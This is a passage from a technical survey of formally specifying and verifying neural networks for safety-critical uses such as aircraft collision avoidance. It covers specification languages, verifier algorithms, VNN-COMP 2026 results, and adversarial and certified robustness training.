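Before a verifier can check any of these requirements, an engineer has to write it in a language the verifier accepts. Most tools use VNN-LIB. Its first version could describe only one network with one input and one output, and it had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a replacement that can refer to several networks, or to the same network twice, which makes relations between inputs much easier to state.

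The faulty alarm shows the benefit. The flight number should make no difference, so two situations that differ only in the flight number must give the same result. Number the inputs from 0 to 3, for low altitude, gear up, no override and flight 417. The core of the query is:

```
(declare-network alarm
  (declare-input X real [4])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network alarm_copy
  (equal-to alarm)
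  (declare-input V real [4])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (== X[2] V[2]))
(assert (!= Y[0] W[0]))
```

A query describes a violation, and the verifier searches for inputs that make every assertion true. If further lines limited each input to 0 or 1, the verifier would find a violation in the faulty network, a pair of inputs that both have low altitude, gear up and no override but differ in whether the flight is 417. For a network with a weight of 0 on the flight number, it would prove that no such pair exists. With the MC/DC analogue, an engineer had to use judgement to make that distinction.

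The query also does not require anyone to suspect flight 417. It corresponds to DO-333's condition that the code has no unintended data flow, so it contributes a little to Aim 2. The query works because each input has a meaning, which lets an engineer declare that the flight number must not matter. An engineer could not declare that about the pixel in row 12, column 40.

Version 2.0 of the format also lets an engineer compare two networks with the same structure but different weights, for example before and after retraining, or place conditions on the values in a hidden layer. The query states the number type, and "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding errors. The only arithmetic the format supports is addition, subtraction and multiplication. A power-grid benchmark proposed for the competition needed sines and cosines, so its network computes them instead.

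Version 2.0 of the language has been adopted quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track had a 2.0 version, and four of the six in its extended track existed only in 2.0, including a set of 50 monotonicity problems. Still, the specifications for image classifiers were nearly all forms of robustness. A richer language helps people who have a requirement they couldn't write down before, but it doesn't supply the missing requirement for pedestrians.

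### Training with logical constraints

Developers can also use a partial specification during training. Training reduces the network's measured error, called the loss, so a rule first has to become a number. DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics"), a system by Marc Fischer and colleagues, does this with a few translations, which *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) sets out:

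- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0)
- "A and B" becomes penalty(A) + penalty(B)
- "A or B" becomes penalty(A) × penalty(B)

In DL2, a penalty of zero means the rule holds. DL2 adds the penalties of A and B to express "A and B", so the sum is zero only if both hold. It multiplies them to express "A or B", so the product is zero if either holds. It treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

Suppose the drone's developers want this rule: if the altimeter reads more than 50 feet, the score for "landed" must not exceed the score for "in the air". Either the height is at most 50 or the first score is at most the second, so:

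penalty = max(height − 50, 0) × max(landed − in air, 0)

At 60 feet, with scores of 0.7 for "landed" and 0.2 for "in the air", the penalty is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The training program adds it to the ordinary loss and reduces the two together:

total loss = ordinary loss + (chosen weight × penalty)

The size of a penalty can be misleading. The same wrong scores at 250 feet give a penalty of 100, which is twenty times as large, although the mistake is no worse in kind. Other systems translate "and" and "or" differently, and *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) provides a common language for comparing them.

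The rule itself may also be wrong, even if it sounds obvious. This one contradicts the landings with a broken altimeter that Banks and Ashmore wanted in the data. If the altimeter were stuck at 100 feet, a network that satisfied the rule would classify a landed drone as still flying.

Even with a good rule, a low penalty on the training data doesn't prove that the network follows the rule on other inputs. For example, a rule might require the alarm's output to be at least 1 when altitude is low, the gear is up and there is no override, with a penalty of max(1 − alarm, 0). The faulty neuron outputs exactly 1 in that situation on every flight except 417, so if the data contains no examples from flight 417, the penalty is zero and does nothing to correct the weight. Averaging the penalty can also hide a violation that is in the data. If 9,999 examples have no penalty and one has a penalty of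 0.5, the average is 0.00005.

A training program can search around each example for inputs with a higher penalty. This helps, but failing to find such an input does not prove that none exists. Ashmore and Banks also count logical constraints as partly meeting Aim 1. These constraints make a network more likely to satisfy a specification, but a verifier still has to check whether it does.

### When the specification is a table

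Aircraft collision avoidance is the main exception, because a complete specification exists. ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace TCAS II, which warns today's airline pilots of approaching aircraft. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, adds turns. Its five horizontal advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

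Its designers used a program to derive the rules for choosing among these advisories, rather than writing them by hand. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various new situations with known probabilities. The program calculated the expected cost of each advisory in each situation and stored the results in a set of tables. The system looks up the costs for the current distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, then issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

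The tables are too large for the aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output takes hundreds of gigabytes, and that the horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after being reduced by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, and these take up about 3 MB in all, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). The networks compress a known concept rather than learn an unknown one from examples, so the right answer can be looked up in the tables.

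The networks do not imitate the tables exactly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it called for a turn. Five networks may not represent all 45, but the pattern shows why an accuracy target is the weakest specification in the list. Most encounters need no action, so a network can have a high overall score and still perform poorly in the encounters that do.

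A complete specification can also be wrong. Verification researchers have long used ten safety properties as a standard benchmark for the ACAS Xu networks, and Boniol and colleagues checked these properties against the tables themselves. Four of the ten failed for at least one of the five tables, and each counterexample was an actual table entry. The original proofs covered only some of the networks, so a few of these failures may involve situations that nobody intended the property to cover. Still, the properties and the tables are both credible specifications of the same system, and where they conflict, an engineer has to decide which one to correct.

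### Safety Nets

Since every entry has a known right answer, engineers can find all of a network's mistakes and store the corrections. Mathieu Damour and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as the Safety Net. They divided the possible encounters into boxes whose edges lie on the table's values, and used verifiers to check that every advisory the network could give in each box was consistent with the table. If the verifiers could not confirm a box, its table entries went into the Safety Net. The study covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left until the loss of vertical separation.

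Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check. They worked with HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance that resemble early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. The method has five steps:

1. Take the grid of situations in the reference table. Each of the 40 HCAS networks covers 53,792 grid points, and each of the nine VCAS networks covers 4,053,465.
2. Train each network on every point. There are no unseen cases to hold back for testing, so memorising the data is the aim.
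3. Run the trained network at every point and compare its advisory with the table's.
4. Store each point where they differ, with the correct advisory, in a small lookup table.
5. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the lookup table, use the stored advisory, and otherwise use the network's.

The combined system agrees with the reference table at every grid point by construction. A worse network needs a larger lookup table but gives no more wrong answers. The final systems came out like this:

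| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement of the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

These percentages correspond to roughly 7,500 stored corrections for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

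This is the strongest result available on test coverage. Aim 1 holds at every grid point because someone has checked each one. Aim 2 also holds there because the table prescribes an output for each point, which rules out unrequested behaviour. If the flight number were part of the grid, the comparison would reveal an exception for one flight.

However, the guarantee covers only the grid points. HCAS lists distances of 40,000 and 48,000 feet with nothing in between, and angles in steps of nine degrees, so the system treats an intruder at 43,000 feet as if it were at 40,000. The original table-based systems instead interpolate the scores between neighbouring entries. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between grid points, so their guarantee is stronger, but it applies to a much smaller set of encounters.

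Both systems are also much simplified. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards allow speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion grid points for each network, and they present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not a forecast.

The memory saving is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against the 4 GiB that the much larger ACAS X table needs. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, so a plain list storing each point's advisory in one byte would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. For VCAS, such a list would take about 35 MiB. A network might still be worth using at full scale, but these experiments do not show that.

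Boniol and colleagues' own method raises the same doubt with the real ACAS Xu tables. It converts each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the input that stores repeated patterns only once. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory or using a neural network. The diagrams drop the scores of the other advisories, which the system needs when several aircraft approach at once. The same limitation should apply to Christensen and colleagues' networks, which learned only the best advisory for each point. So the clearest success in specifying a network completely comes from a problem that may not need a network, as Banks and Ashmore's remark about exact behaviour would suggest.

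Perception networks can't be specified by listing every possible input with its right answer. A picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28 with 256 shades of grey, can take about 10^1,888 forms, far too many to list. The bigger obstacle is that no calculation can supply the right answers for images from, say, a car's camera. People can label some of the pictures, but developers then have to work with less complete specifications: a few properties, robustness around the labelled examples, and a score on a test set.

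## What can a formal proof about a network establish?

A formal proof covers a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer chooses a set of inputs X and a condition on the outputs, and a verifier tries to show that:

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies the condition

Here f is the function the network computes. Each test checks a single x, so tests at 200 and 2,000 feet could miss the wrong altitude limit in the alarm program. An attempted proof for every altitude below 500 feet would expose it.

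A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the specification. If it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide, the result is "unknown". A sound verifier is also complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time.

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU neuron either passes on its total (it is active) or outputs zero (it is inactive). If every neuron's state were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and efficient methods can decide whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. But the states depend on the input, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

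In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The argument shows that a verifier could solve a famous puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, set out the pieces that turn a puzzle into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

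- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- and(x₁, …, xₙ) = x₁ + … + xₙ

The "or" piece outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The "and" piece adds the results for all n clauses, so its output reaches n only if every clause is true. A verifier that can decide whether the output can reach n can therefore solve the puzzle.

But a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is a half, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, every "or" outputs 1, and every puzzle appears to have a solution. The construction needs another piece to exclude such values, for example:

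ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

For a small ε and an x between 0 and 1, this equals ε only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a specification can restrict x to those two values by requiring the result to be ε.

Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in how the original proof handled this step and in its argument that a solution is always quick to check. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A separate result shows the same for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). A fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, however, would make the problem tractable.

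NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues used a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, turned into networks in much this way. Four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 puzzles.

### Bounding the output

Most verifiers avoid the combinations for as long as they can. They calculate limits that the output cannot exceed, which may be enough to prove the condition. A network with two neurons shows how:

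y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The task is to prove that y ≤ 1. This is true, because y is simply x without its sign.

Interval bound propagation, the cheapest method, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron forward through the network. A positive weight keeps the two in order and a negative weight swaps them, so the lower limit of a neuron's total is:

lower limit = (positive weights × lower limits of inputs) + (negative weights × upper limits of inputs) + bias

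In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but does not prove y ≤ 1, because the method discards the fact that the two neurons share an input and can't both output 1.

Such losses build up with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaces some tighter bounds with interval bounds to save memory. In a digit-reading network described as two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds barely changed. With four layers they moved by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792, which makes them useless for proving anything.

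Linear relaxation keeps track of what neurons have in common. DeepPoly and CROWN are well-known versions. If a neuron's total z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the bent graph of ReLU fits between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2 and the one for the second is (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives:

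y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, and the proof is finished. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its lines until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear formula, and its largest value over a range of inputs is easy to find.

Set-based tools preserve the connection between neurons in a different way. The values that enter the two neurons, x and −x, form a line segment in the plane. Interval bounds replace that segment with the whole square around it, including the impossible corner where both values are 1. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that instead uses "star sets", shapes defined by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far to go in each.

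Straight lines are not always enough. Take a pair of neurons that limits a command to 0.5:

w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

To prove w ≤ 0.5, linear relaxation needs the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

w ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5)

With λ = 0, this only shows that w ≤ 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound, but the best bound any slope gives here is w ≤ 0.75, at λ = 0.5. That is still too loose to prove the property, so the result is "unknown" even though the property holds.

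### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is negative, both neurons are inactive and w = 0. If x is zero or more, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so w ≤ x − λ(x − 0.5), and λ = 1 gives w ≤ 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the property. The same split also makes the interval method work in the first example. On each side of zero, one neuron outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so y ≤ 1.

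Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the general procedure:

1. Use a bounding method to calculate a safety margin, which is positive if no output within the limits violates the condition.
2. If the margin is positive, close the case.
3. If not, choose a neuron whose state is still open, and create one case in which it is active and another in which it is inactive.
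4. Repeat until every case is closed, or until a case with every neuron fixed still violates the condition.

At worst, the number of cases doubles with every neuron, but the margin usually becomes positive long before all the neurons are fixed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the margin nearly always rises as the splits accumulate, so they made several splits at once and skipped many of the intermediate checks. This cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent.

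A tool can also split the range of an input, which works well for networks with few inputs. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds the assumption behind each split into the bounding calculation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

Solver-based search starts from the conditions instead of the bounds. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear conditions. It gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its total and one for its output, and at first doesn't require them to satisfy the ReLU rule. To look for a violation of y ≤ 1, it might start with x = 0 and a first neuron that outputs 1.01. This satisfies the linear conditions but breaks the ReLU rule, since the output for x = 0 should be 0. Reluplex then repairs such violations one at a time. If the repairs to a neuron keep failing, it considers the neuron's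 two states separately. Here both lead to a contradiction, which proves that y ≤ 1.

This avoids splitting many neurons. Marabou, a later tool from the same line of work, measures the total violation of the ReLU rules and tries to reduce it to zero. NeuralSAT borrows another idea from puzzle solvers and records combinations of neuron states that have led to a contradiction, so it can skip every later case that contains them.

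### Collision avoidance in 2017 and now

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

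The ten benchmark properties for these networks come from that study. The competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Graphics processors explain only part of the progress, because nnenum solved 183 without one, though it gave one wrong answer.

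Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 do not. Some of the properties also fail for the tables the networks imitate, so the violations do not necessarily mean the networks are unsafe.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. The 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A problem is one network with one specification and a time limit, often around 100 seconds.

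A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. These are the results for the 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems of the main track, for the top six tools and a simple baseline:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
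| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 52.7% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best approach is still linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The newcomer in second place shows that building such a tool has become much easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

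Showing that a network fails is often easy, and most of the effort in modern verifiers goes into proving that it doesn't. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then attempts a proof by linear relaxation, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs.

The solve rates also vary a lot between benchmarks. These are some of the winner's results:

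| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large photograph classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium photograph classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
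| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of only +1 or −1 | about 0.9–1.8 million | about 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameter count clearly does not determine whether a proof succeeds. The winner solved every problem on a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third unsolved on transformers about two thousand times smaller. The choice of problems explains part of this. The large network's 18 problems include changes to a single pixel, while the designers of the transformer benchmark removed every problem that a basic relaxation could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark is poor at exposing mistaken proofs because its designers also removed most problems with a known counterexample.

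"Solved" can also be misleading, because it covers finding a counterexample as well as proving a property. The winner solved 80 per cent of the traffic-sign problems, all with counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the properties. In the extended track, five tools tried 50 problems on whether the output of ACAS Xu networks moves in one consistent direction as an input changes, and four of the tools found a violation in all 50.

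Because the designers select the problems, the overall rate of 94 per cent does not predict how a verifier would do on a new network. One benchmark's makers got a better indication by running α,β-CROWN on every image in the test sets of six classifiers, a total of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5 per cent of the problems timed out, and 14 per cent did for one of the wider networks. The six networks were trained for provable robustness, so ordinary networks may well be harder to verify.

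Memory also limits bounding methods, which must keep the weights and the slopes of all the lines on the graphics processor. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network with a layer of this size between two processors, which halved the peak memory on each from about 27 to 13.5 GB. When they combined this sharing with branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights will not be enough for larger networks.

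When exact analysis is impractical, Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical mode. It runs the network on sampled inputs and calculates a region that should contain the outputs with a stated probability. Its computing time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on the network's structure, so it can handle large networks that divide medical images into regions. But its guarantee allows for rare exceptions, such as a fault that appears on only one flight number.

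### Measured against DO-333

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, first requires the proof to cover each requirement fully, under known and justified assumptions. For a stated property and region, a network proof can provide this coverage better than any set of tests. Testing every combination of only a hundred values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs would take ten billion tests and still leave gaps between the values, which a proof covers. Such a proof is strong evidence for Aim 1, provided that the region matches the conditions of use and the proof applies to the software that runs on the aircraft.

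The faulty alarm neuron shows that whether a verifier finds a fault depends on the input region. Suppose the property is that the output is at least 1 when altitude is low, the gear is up and there is no override. If the region allows f, the input for flight 417, to be either 0 or 1, the verifier returns f = 1 as a counterexample. If the engineer fixes f at 0, perhaps because none of the recorded data came from that flight, the proof succeeds even though the alarm can still fail on flight 417.

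The specification then doesn't fix the output for flight 417, so it fails DO-333's second condition, that the requirements fix an output for every input. The ten ACAS Xu properties fall far short of that condition. Regions for image networks can be extremely small. In one benchmark, on which the winner solved 99 of 100 problems, the network has to recognise an object while a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs about such regions cover almost none of the pictures the camera could take.

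Formal verification is more promising for controllers with few inputs. Another benchmark covers safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six inputs. A certificate is a network that identifies states from which the system can stay safe. The specification covers the entire range of states, and three tools solved all 12 problems. Verification therefore left no part of that range unchecked, but only for the specified properties.

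A verifier can also check for unintended data flow, as in the query about the flight number, but only where the inputs have a meaning. Unlike coverage, it can help developers remove extraneous code. If the limits show that a neuron stays inactive for every input in the region, developers can remove it without changing any output there. But they cannot trace the active neurons to requirements. One competition benchmark uses a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more neurons in an undecided state, which makes the proof harder. Developers can therefore infer little about the intended behaviour from a network's internal structure, and Aim 2 remains unmet for any behaviour that no property describes.

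### Requirements for the whole system

Some requirements are much easier to state for a whole system than for the network inside it. For example, requiring that two aircraft stay apart is easier than specifying the right advice to a pilot in every situation. Closed-loop verification checks such a requirement by combining the network with a mathematical model of what it controls. The verifier starts with a set of possible situations and calculates every command the network might give. It then uses the model to work out every situation that could follow, and repeats the process from there. If none of these situations is forbidden, the system is safe for the period covered.

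Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four tools on 12 such problems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. In one problem, a network controls the speed of a car when the car in front suddenly brakes. One of the tools, CORA, proved in about three seconds that the distance between the cars stays above a safe minimum for the next five seconds of driving. On a spacecraft docking problem, the sets of possible states CORA computed grew so large that it could neither prove nor disprove the requirement, although every simulated run looked stable.

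A version of the vertical collision avoidance system shows what such a result depends on. Nine small networks advise a pilot once a second. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. The pilot can follow an instruction more or less firmly, and CORA simplified this by assuming either a middling response or the one that brings the aircraft closest together:

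| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middling response | Least favourable response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, safety depends on the pilot as well as the network. At the two higher speeds, the network may not be the cause of the violation. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is about 10.7 feet per second squared. If an aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and accelerates upward that hard from the first moment, it is still only 99.5 feet above the other after two seconds, so no advice could have prevented the violation.

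The violation is also not a near-collision, which the benchmark defines as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. The requirement applies only to altitude, at a time when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. Closed-loop verification lets engineers state the requirement they care about, but they must also justify the model of the aircraft, the assumptions about the pilot and the choice of starting situations.

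## How much does robustness to small input changes show?

Robustness is the easiest requirement to state for an image classifier, and verifiers check it more often than any other. No formula separates pictures of pedestrians from other pictures, but we can require that the classifier's answer stay the same when a few pixels become slightly darker, because the picture still shows a pedestrian.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits two groups with discovering the problem. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade a trained classifier by calculating a small change to its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. These look like the original to a person. Generating them takes little computation, but they rarely arise by chance,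 so ordinary testing seldom finds them.

A network f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if:

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Most studies measure distance as the largest change to any single value. CIFAR-10, the usual test collection, has 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. A radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

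### Attacks, and training against them

The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the radius.
2. Calculate how the network's error would respond to a small change in each value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit.
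5. Repeat until the network gives a wrong answer or the allotted steps run out.

An attack can disprove robustness but can't prove it, because the search follows the gradient to a nearby maximum of the loss and may miss a higher one elsewhere within the radius. The 2026 verification competition used this weakness to catch verifiers that report false proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe the SoundnessBench benchmark, whose designers planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding.

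Adversarial training uses the same attack to improve the network. The training program attacks the current network on a batch of training pictures, measures the error on the altered pictures against the original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It then attacks the adjusted network and continues. The aim is to minimise the average, over the training pictures, of

the largest error on any x′ within ε of x

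but the attack may not find the largest error, so the program actually minimises an underestimate.

Adversarial training works well against known attacks, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard in *VanillaBench*. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, it classifies 75.28 per cent correctly.

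That last figure counts the images on which four specific attacks failed. According to Brau and colleagues, defences without guarantees have often looked effective against known attacks, then proved less effective against stronger new attacks or better-tuned old ones.

### Training for proof

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that cannot miss anything. The usual calculation is interval bound propagation, the cheapest of the verifiers' bounding methods. Each round of training has four steps:

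1. Let every value in a training picture vary by up to ε.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest score that each class could receive.
3. Subtract the highest possible score of each rival class from the lowest possible score of the correct one.
4. Adjust the weights to increase these margins.

If the correct class scores at least 2.1 and no rival can exceed 1.8, the margin is at least 0.3, so no permitted change can alter the answer. If a rival might reach 2.4, this lower bound falls to −0.3, and training adjusts the network to raise it.

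Because the intervals are loose, the program now minimises an overestimate of the error. Tighter bounds would seem better, but they produce worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation that tight bounds make the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise. Interval bounds alone also cost a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix the two kinds of training:

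loss = (1 − α) × error under attack + α × worst-case error from the bounds

After training, a verifier checks each test picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved local robustness.

Melis and colleagues show how far apart "no attack succeeded" and "proved" can be. They first trained "teacher" networks on attacks alone. They then trained "student" networks of the same design to give the teacher's answers even under attack, while also improving the margins from the bounds. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

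| Network | Radius | Correct, unaltered | Correct under AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros rest on a small sample. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten pictures and proved none of them robust. The teachers may well be robust on many pictures, but nobody can show it. For the student at 8/255, fewer than one picture in a hundred withstood the attacks but lacked a proof. Achieving that certainty lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points.

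### The best current figures

The networks behind the competition's certified-training benchmark do a little better at the smaller radius. Ladner and colleagues report 83.54 per cent standard and 66.04 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255, and 57.19 and 35.49 per cent at 8/255. A picture does not count as certified if its check times out, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks on the benchmark's networks timed out. For the 2/255 network, time-outs made up 6.58 per cent of the checks, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy to at most 72.62 per cent. For the 8/255 network, they made up only 1.34 per cent, so better verifiers would hardly help.

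SortNet, a different kind of network, reaches 40.39 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 and 54.84 per cent standard accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Its design limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this family the unquestioned state of the art for that radius.

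Otherwise progress at 8/255 has stalled. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned older and newer methods in the same way and found only modest differences between them at this radius. They also note that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, the results were always worse, so many published figures are probably too high.

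### Guarantees without a verifier

Networks like SortNet have a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that their scores cannot change by more than L times the distance the input moves. For Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), this gives a certified radius directly:

radius = (top score − runner-up's score) ÷ (L × √2)

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is about 0.35, and finding it takes a single run of the network. Networks made of standard layers usually have a Lipschitz constant too, but the easy estimate, multiplying the layers' constants, tends to give a huge L and a radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1 and train for large margins. Brau and colleagues plot the difference for one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while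 a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

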